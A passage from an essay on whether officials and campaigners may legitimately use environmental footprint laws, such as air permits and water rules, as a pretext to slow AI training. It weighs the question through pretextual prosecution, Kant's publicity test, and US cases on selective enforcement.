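| Officials consider milder options | Brazil showed that the alternatives were inadequate | Japan hadn't studied using fewer whales | Mexico refused renewal although Tecmed had agreed to move |

A convincing water rule would start from measurements of the aquifer and apply to breweries as well as data centers. It would let a company comply by any method that saved enough water, and officials would relax it if the aquifer recovered. A convincing energy rule would limit a site's total consumption, whether its chips trained models or rendered films. A company could comply with either rule and keep training models. If officials changed the rule to stop the training, they would remove much of the evidence that its purpose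 was to save water or energy.

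## Is it legitimate to use footprint laws for safety goals?

Even if people who fear AI can legally use footprint laws to slow training, whether they should is a separate question. Judges have their own reasons for not examining a regulator's motives, so a regulator who would win in court may still be doing something wrong.

### The Al Capone strategy

The most useful literature on this question is about criminal law. By 1931 much of America knew that Al Capone sold illegal liquor, bribed officials and had his rivals killed, but prosecutors charged him with failing to pay his income tax because that was easier to prove. Charging someone suspected of one crime with a lesser, unrelated one is known as pretextual prosecution, and *Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005) examines the practice.

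The defendant usually complains of being singled out. The government answers that tax evasion is a real crime, and that a gangster shouldn't escape punishment for small crimes because he has also committed large ones. Richman and Stuntz largely accept this answer. The authorities can't prosecute everyone who cheats on their taxes or lies under oath, so they need some way to choose. Choosing people they suspect of something worse saves money and reduces the risk of a serious injustice.

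Richman and Stuntz object for a different reason, which is that the public loses information. Voters who see a murderer convicted of murder learn that somebody solved the crime. Capone's conviction mainly taught other gangsters to avoid publicity and appear to pay their taxes. Later, the Justice Department charged terrorism suspects with immigration offences and other lesser crimes, then couldn't show the public that it had caught real terrorists.

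An agency that stopped a training run over gas turbines would have the same trouble. Other developers would learn to buy cleaner turbines. The agency couldn't claim to have prevented a disaster, because nobody would have examined the model.

The comparison with Capone also makes the agency look better than it should. Capone's prosecutors used tax law against a man who had also broken laws against bootlegging and murder. Training a powerful model is generally legal, so an agency that uses air law to stop it for safety reasons is enforcing a ban that no legislature has passed. Prison also ended Capone's criminal career, while a company can resume training once it gets its permit.

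Richman and Stuntz would keep the strategy for terrorism cases, where they think there may be no realistic alternative. A safety advocate could make the same argument about AI, since no US law requires a license for a training run. The argument is only half convincing, because the prosecutors already had a law against terrorism and lacked proof, while the advocate has no law to enforce. The normal remedy for that is to persuade a legislature to pass one.

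### The argument in favor

The case for using footprint laws has four premises:

1. Data centers do real environmental harm.
2. Environmental laws bind everyone, whatever else the enforcer wants.
3. People in politics usually have mixed motives, and we don't normally condemn them for it.
4. If a danger is grave and no law deals with it directly, delaying it is valuable.

The first premise is true of some sites and exaggerated for others. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* rejects the idea that Chinese propaganda explains the opposition, and describes genuine public concern about electricity rates, water and the environment. But Masley found that nearly every popular story he checked about data centers left out a simple fact that undermined it. *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, an undergraduate essay, argues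 that the principles that would justify a construction ban would also justify similar restrictions on much of the technology we already use. That is a good argument against blanket bans, but it doesn't excuse a company with unpermitted turbines, which is breaking a rule that already applies to its neighbours.

The second premise is the strongest. The company had a duty to get a permit, whatever the director privately thought. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of traffic stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996), holding that police who see a traffic violation may stop the driver even if they really want to look for drugs.

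Monroe Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics whom Richman and Stuntz discuss, thought this kind of reasoning gave officials too much power, because a determined prosecutor could find something to charge almost anyone with. Finding a violation at a large industrial site is even easier, because the site has to meet many permit conditions. Making a company comply with the law doesn't wrong it, but the official may still have chosen unfairly whom to pursue.

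Environmental groups supply plenty of evidence for the third premise. Food & Water Watch (2026) argues for a moratorium because of fossil fuels and water, and also cites lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation. By November, two of the group's staff were asking for more in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, which called AI's advance a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026). The same month, Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presented a proposed "Limits to AI Act" as an answer both to the risk of losing control of AI and to AI's pollution and use of energy and water.

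These campaigners can legitimately have several reasons for acting, but mixed motives become a problem when the environmental reason alone wouldn't have been enough to justify the campaign. The International Court of Justice asked whether research alone justified Japan's whaling program, and the same question works fairly well as a moral test here.

The fourth premise is harder to assess. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) defends moratoria as a way to buy time against very rich companies. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* notes that rules on energy, water and utility rates can block large projects just as a moratorium would. But the extra time helps only if people use it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a forum post by someone who takes extinction risk seriously, asks what Sanders plans to do with that time.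 The post's guess is that a full year without construction might delay frontier capabilities by only months, because companies would do better research on the chips they already have.

Fortune's count of 75 delayed or cancelled projects probably overstates what opponents have achieved. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) finds that opponents do best against speculative proposals that were unlikely to succeed anyway, while well-funded projects, such as one in Michigan backed by OpenAI and Oracle, go ahead.

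Some advocates would reply that even a tiny delay is worthwhile when everyone's life is at stake, but this argument relies on an invented probability. If a four-month pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive. That arithmetic is correct, but the pause might just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. The calculation would also justify forging the air-quality data. Most people who accept the premise would refuse to do that, so they already agree that the size of the danger doesn't determine which methods are acceptable.

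### Would the plan survive being announced?

The most common moral objection is that officials owe the public their real reasons. Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity, meaning that openly admitting it would defeat the plan.

The director in the pretext example fails the test because nobody could announce their principle and still act on it. That principle is roughly "I cite air quality because I want to stop this model and air quality is the reason I'm allowed to give." A director who says "these turbines are illegal, the fumes harm people, and I'd also be glad if the training stopped" has much less to hide. Kant recognised that an action can pass the test and still be unjust, because a powerful enough government can announce an injustice and commit it anyway.

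Governments keep some secrets legitimately. Police drive unmarked cars, for example, because a patrol that announced its position would be useless. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that secrecy can be acceptable if citizens have been able to debate openly whether to allow it. A legislature could in principle debate whether air agencies may act on a fear of AI without disclosing that fear. It is hard to see why legislators who shared the fear would choose this over giving the job to an AI regulator.

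Campaigners also have a reason not to be fully candid. Social Change Lab, a research group, tested eleven arguments about AI on 3,467 people in a randomised trial. According to Waging Nonviolence, environmental impacts best predicted willingness to act, and extinction risk came last. Someone who cares only about extinction could win more support by talking about water. That is deceptive if they don't believe what they say about water, but otherwise it is ordinary persuasion.

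Masley opposes using misleading environmental statistics to advance AI safety goals. He argues that people who make claims as extreme as those about AI risk need others to trust them on simple facts, and he expects bad statistics to attract people who think lazily about other questions too. He knows of no AI safety group that deliberately uses such statistics.

Other people in the same circles have suggested tactics that come closer to being illegitimate. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an alliance with data-center opponents. The writer imagines asking a relative who is a county commissioner to expand a data-center ban so that it also stops AI companies from releasing untested models in the county. The county probably couldn't enforce this, but the writer would welcome a legal fight because it would make people think about what an untested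 model is. That plan easily passes Kant's test because its whole purpose is publicity. The writer also suggests putting a clause about frontier models into a statewide ballot measure, and accepts that most voters might not notice it. This second plan would fail the test if it depended on voters not noticing the clause.

Candor also matters because environmental agencies lack expertise in AI risk. An air agency employs people who can model how nitrogen dioxide spreads, but probably nobody who can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen. The agency can enforce an air permit without that expertise as long as fear of AI doesn't affect its decisions. But if that fear makes an order earlier or harsher, the agency is acting on a judgement it isn't qualified to make. If it also hides the judgement, people who are qualified can't correct it.

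### Clean power and foreign sites

Clean power doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. An advocate can fairly reply that a partial tool is better than none and that cleaner air is good anyway, but using footprint laws for safety goals creates a conflict of interest. Suppose the company offers to replace all its turbines within a month if the neighbours drop their lawsuit. The neighbours should probably accept, but a safety advocate who wants the training run stopped would prefer them to refuse, and so has a reason to hope that the site keeps polluting.

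Environmental scholars don't have this conflict. Louise Du Toit, the legal scholar who wrote for Global Government Forum, wants AI companies to disclose their energy and water use, followed by limits and perhaps efficiency labels for consumers. A company that reduced the environmental footprint of its training would be doing what she wants.

A more serious objection is that data centers may move abroad, which could make the danger worse. Purser, in Asterisk, cites a projection that data-center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, and notes that Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post by a writer worried about existential risk, reports that people have already used the lack of American sites to justify putting huge numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which the writer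 considers far worse for safety. A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a post about using local opposition to building, compares zoning AI companies out of data centers to using zoning to make Elon Musk homeless.

Masley also fears that restrictions would spread computing across smaller buildings, where frontier training would be harder to find. Anyone who hopes for an international AI agreement with inspectors should want training to stay in a few large buildings.

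Opposition to data centers is spreading abroad too, and if enough countries restricted them, companies would have fewer places to go. In the Netherlands, Meta planned a 200 MW data center outside the town of Zeewolde. Waging Nonviolence recounts how local campaigners lost the council vote in December 2021 but then won a council majority and a national moratorium on new hyperscale sites. Meta dropped the plan in July 2022, and the country later confined sites above 70 MW to two locations. But a developer needs only one willing government with enough electricity, and several Gulf states are competing for the business. The objection that companies will build elsewhere therefore counts against blocking construction, though much less against enforcing a running campus's permits.

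The safety argument also tends to leave out the people harmed by displacement. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* concedes that a local moratorium may push building into an area with weaker protections, where other people would breathe the fumes. An environmental group can't count the months of delay as a success in that case, though a safety advocate might.

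### What happens to environmental law

Environmental law could also lose public support if people see it as a weapon for other causes, as happened in California. In 2021 a judge ordered the University of California, Berkeley to freeze its enrolment after neighbours argued that it hadn't properly studied the environmental effects of more students. The state's highest court left the freeze in place on March 3, 2022. Eleven days later the legislature voted unanimously to change the law, and the governor signed the bill the same day. In 2025 the state went much further and exempted a great deal of new urban housing from environmental review.

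Even without a lawsuit about AI safety, though, federal agencies were already loosening rules for data centers because developers wanted to build faster and the president agreed. Such a suit might therefore do little extra damage. But a badly chosen case can also set a precedent that binds later plaintiffs who care only about clean air and never agreed to take that risk.

The AI safety movement could also lose support. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* warns that opponents will dismiss AI regulation as "left-wing populist environmentalism dressed up in safety language." Masley fears that if voters see a construction ban as the toughest position on AI, politicians who support one will get the credit and nobody will regulate the models.

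A reader who commented on Purser's article answered the first worry well. Coalitions usually begin with people who want different things, and people who care about water or jobs may listen to warnings about AI if the speaker also takes their concerns seriously. Jacobin describes the movement as nonpartisan, with conservative farmers in Michigan on the same side as teenagers at a zoning meeting in Georgia. Brookings notes that Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in South Carolina. The alliance so far looks broader than the critics feared, but Masley's worry remains because a broad alliance could still settle for a ban on buildings.

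The last objection is that opponents can copy the technique of using a law for something other than its stated purpose. In the 1880s San Francisco required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building, which was a plausible fire precaution. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved about 80 others, and the Supreme Court found this unconstitutional in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). In April 2025 the Trump administration halted construction of Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York, saying the previous administration had rushed its environmental review. President Trump had disliked wind turbines for years. The administration lifted the order about a month later. Anyone who suspects that the stated reason was a pretext would have trouble objecting if they had supported the same method against an AI company.

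An advocate can answer that officials may act if they would do the same to any other polluter. This rule would allow an order against illegal turbines, but not San Francisco's laundry permits or an order against a wind farm whose review had no real defect. The rule seems right, but it limits the advocate to the delay that sincere environmental enforcement would have caused without any fear of AI.

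### Who owes candor to whom

Private litigants have the least duty to disclose their motives. A resident kept awake by turbines must tell the court the truth about the noise, but she has no general duty to explain why she cares. The moral problem arises when someone else pays for her lawyer. The investor Peter Thiel secretly funded the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against Gawker, a media company that had published an article about Thiel's sexuality. A jury awarded Hogan $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. During the case, Hogan's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have had to pay, which made more sense for someone who wanted to ruin the company than for someone who wanted the money. A safety organisation that funds the resident's case should tell her what it wants and let her decide whether to settle for quieter turbines.

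An agency owes the public much more candor about its reasons, because a legislature gave it its power for a particular purpose. But its officials have a legal reason to be less candid, since an order that mentions the AI model is easier to challenge. They can stay honest by keeping their fear of the model out of the decision as well as the document. The director could remove the company's name and business from the file, ask a colleague to set the terms of the order, and pass any worries about AI to someone with the power to act on them.

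Town councillors are politicians, and part of their job is to represent residents who simply dislike AI. Writers disagree about what residents really object to. In a Gallup poll described by Waging Nonviolence, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant, and the data center's opponents most often gave environmental reasons. Masley thinks opponents mostly mean what they say. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that most of them dislike AI, technology companies and building in general, and settle on water or noise as a reason afterwards.

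If Masley is right, a council that cites noise is reporting its residents' views. If the other view is right, the council misleads the company, which may spend millions on quieter fans and then find that nothing would have satisfied the town. People rely on a stated reason to work out what they need to change. A council that would also refuse a silent data center should say so, even if state law then obliges it to approve the project.

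A legislature has the least excuse for hiding its reasons, because it can usually act on the real ones. Senator Bernie Sanders has been fairly open about his. According to his office, he and Representative Greg Casar have a separate bill that would pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that people can't fully control. That bill doesn't depend on data centers' environmental footprint.

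Bernie Sanders has been less careful about other people's reasons. When Denver announced a data-center moratorium in February, his Senate office presented it as support for his proposal. Purser objects that Denver acted because of land use and electricity, and that Congress shouldn't conflate protecting communities with governing AI "for expediency's sake". A bill may lawfully do both, but then nobody can tell from a vote for it which part the legislators wanted.

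### Ten violations and one lawsuit

Suppose a state air agency discovers ten sites running similar gas turbines without permits. One is the company's 100 MW data center, and the others include a foundry, a brewery and a hospital. The agency has the resources for one full enforcement case this year. The director sues the data center and sends warning letters to the other nine.

An American court would almost certainly let the case go ahead. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected a claim of unfair selection by a man prosecuted for not registering for the draft. About 674,000 young men had failed to register, and he had repeatedly written to say that he never would. To block the director's suit, the company would have to show that the director chose it on a forbidden ground, such as race or speech, or had no rational basis for the choice. A limited budget is a rational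 basis for suing one violator out of ten.

Whether the director chose well depends on the reason. Richman and Stuntz defend prosecuting celebrities for crimes that the authorities can punish only occasionally, because a famous defendant guarantees publicity and so deters more people. By the same logic, suing the best-known company might frighten the other nine into applying for permits. The legal scholar Robert Gordon, whom they quote, would prefer something like a random audit. He thinks a public figure who is made an example of for something that would earn most people a minor sanction ends up looking like a martyr.

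It also matters how the agency found the violations. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson warned federal prosecutors against choosing a person first and then looking for a crime (Anderson 2009, *Federal Crimes and the Destruction of Law*). The director has avoided that danger if inspectors checked every large turbine in the state, but has done roughly what Jackson described if they visited the data center because the director feared its model and came across the other nine by accident.

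Suppose the director did choose the data center out of fear of the model. The company can't complain much, since it broke the law, but the people who live near the foundry have a better complaint. If 3,000 of them breathe its fumes and only 300 people live near the data center, an agency concerned with air quality would have started with the foundry. The director has left the larger group exposed for a reason that nobody told them and that has nothing to do with the agency's work.

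If the numbers were reversed, the data center would be the right choice and the director's fear would do no harm. If they were equal, the fear would only break a tie. Breaking a tie is the most defensible use of the fear, because no group of neighbours loses on average. But a coin toss would be just as good for the air, and it wouldn't make an air official the judge of an AI model.

The director could avoid most of these problems by publishing the agency's criteria before the inspections, such as how many people each site exposes and how long it has operated illegally. The agency should also offer the data center the same terms as the brewery. If the brewery may run at half power while it waits for a permit, the data center should be allowed to do the same, even though half power may be enough to finish the training run. If the agency sues the foundry next year, it was probably working through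 a list, but if it never reopens the other nine files, residents near the foundry can reasonably conclude that the case against the data center was about AI.
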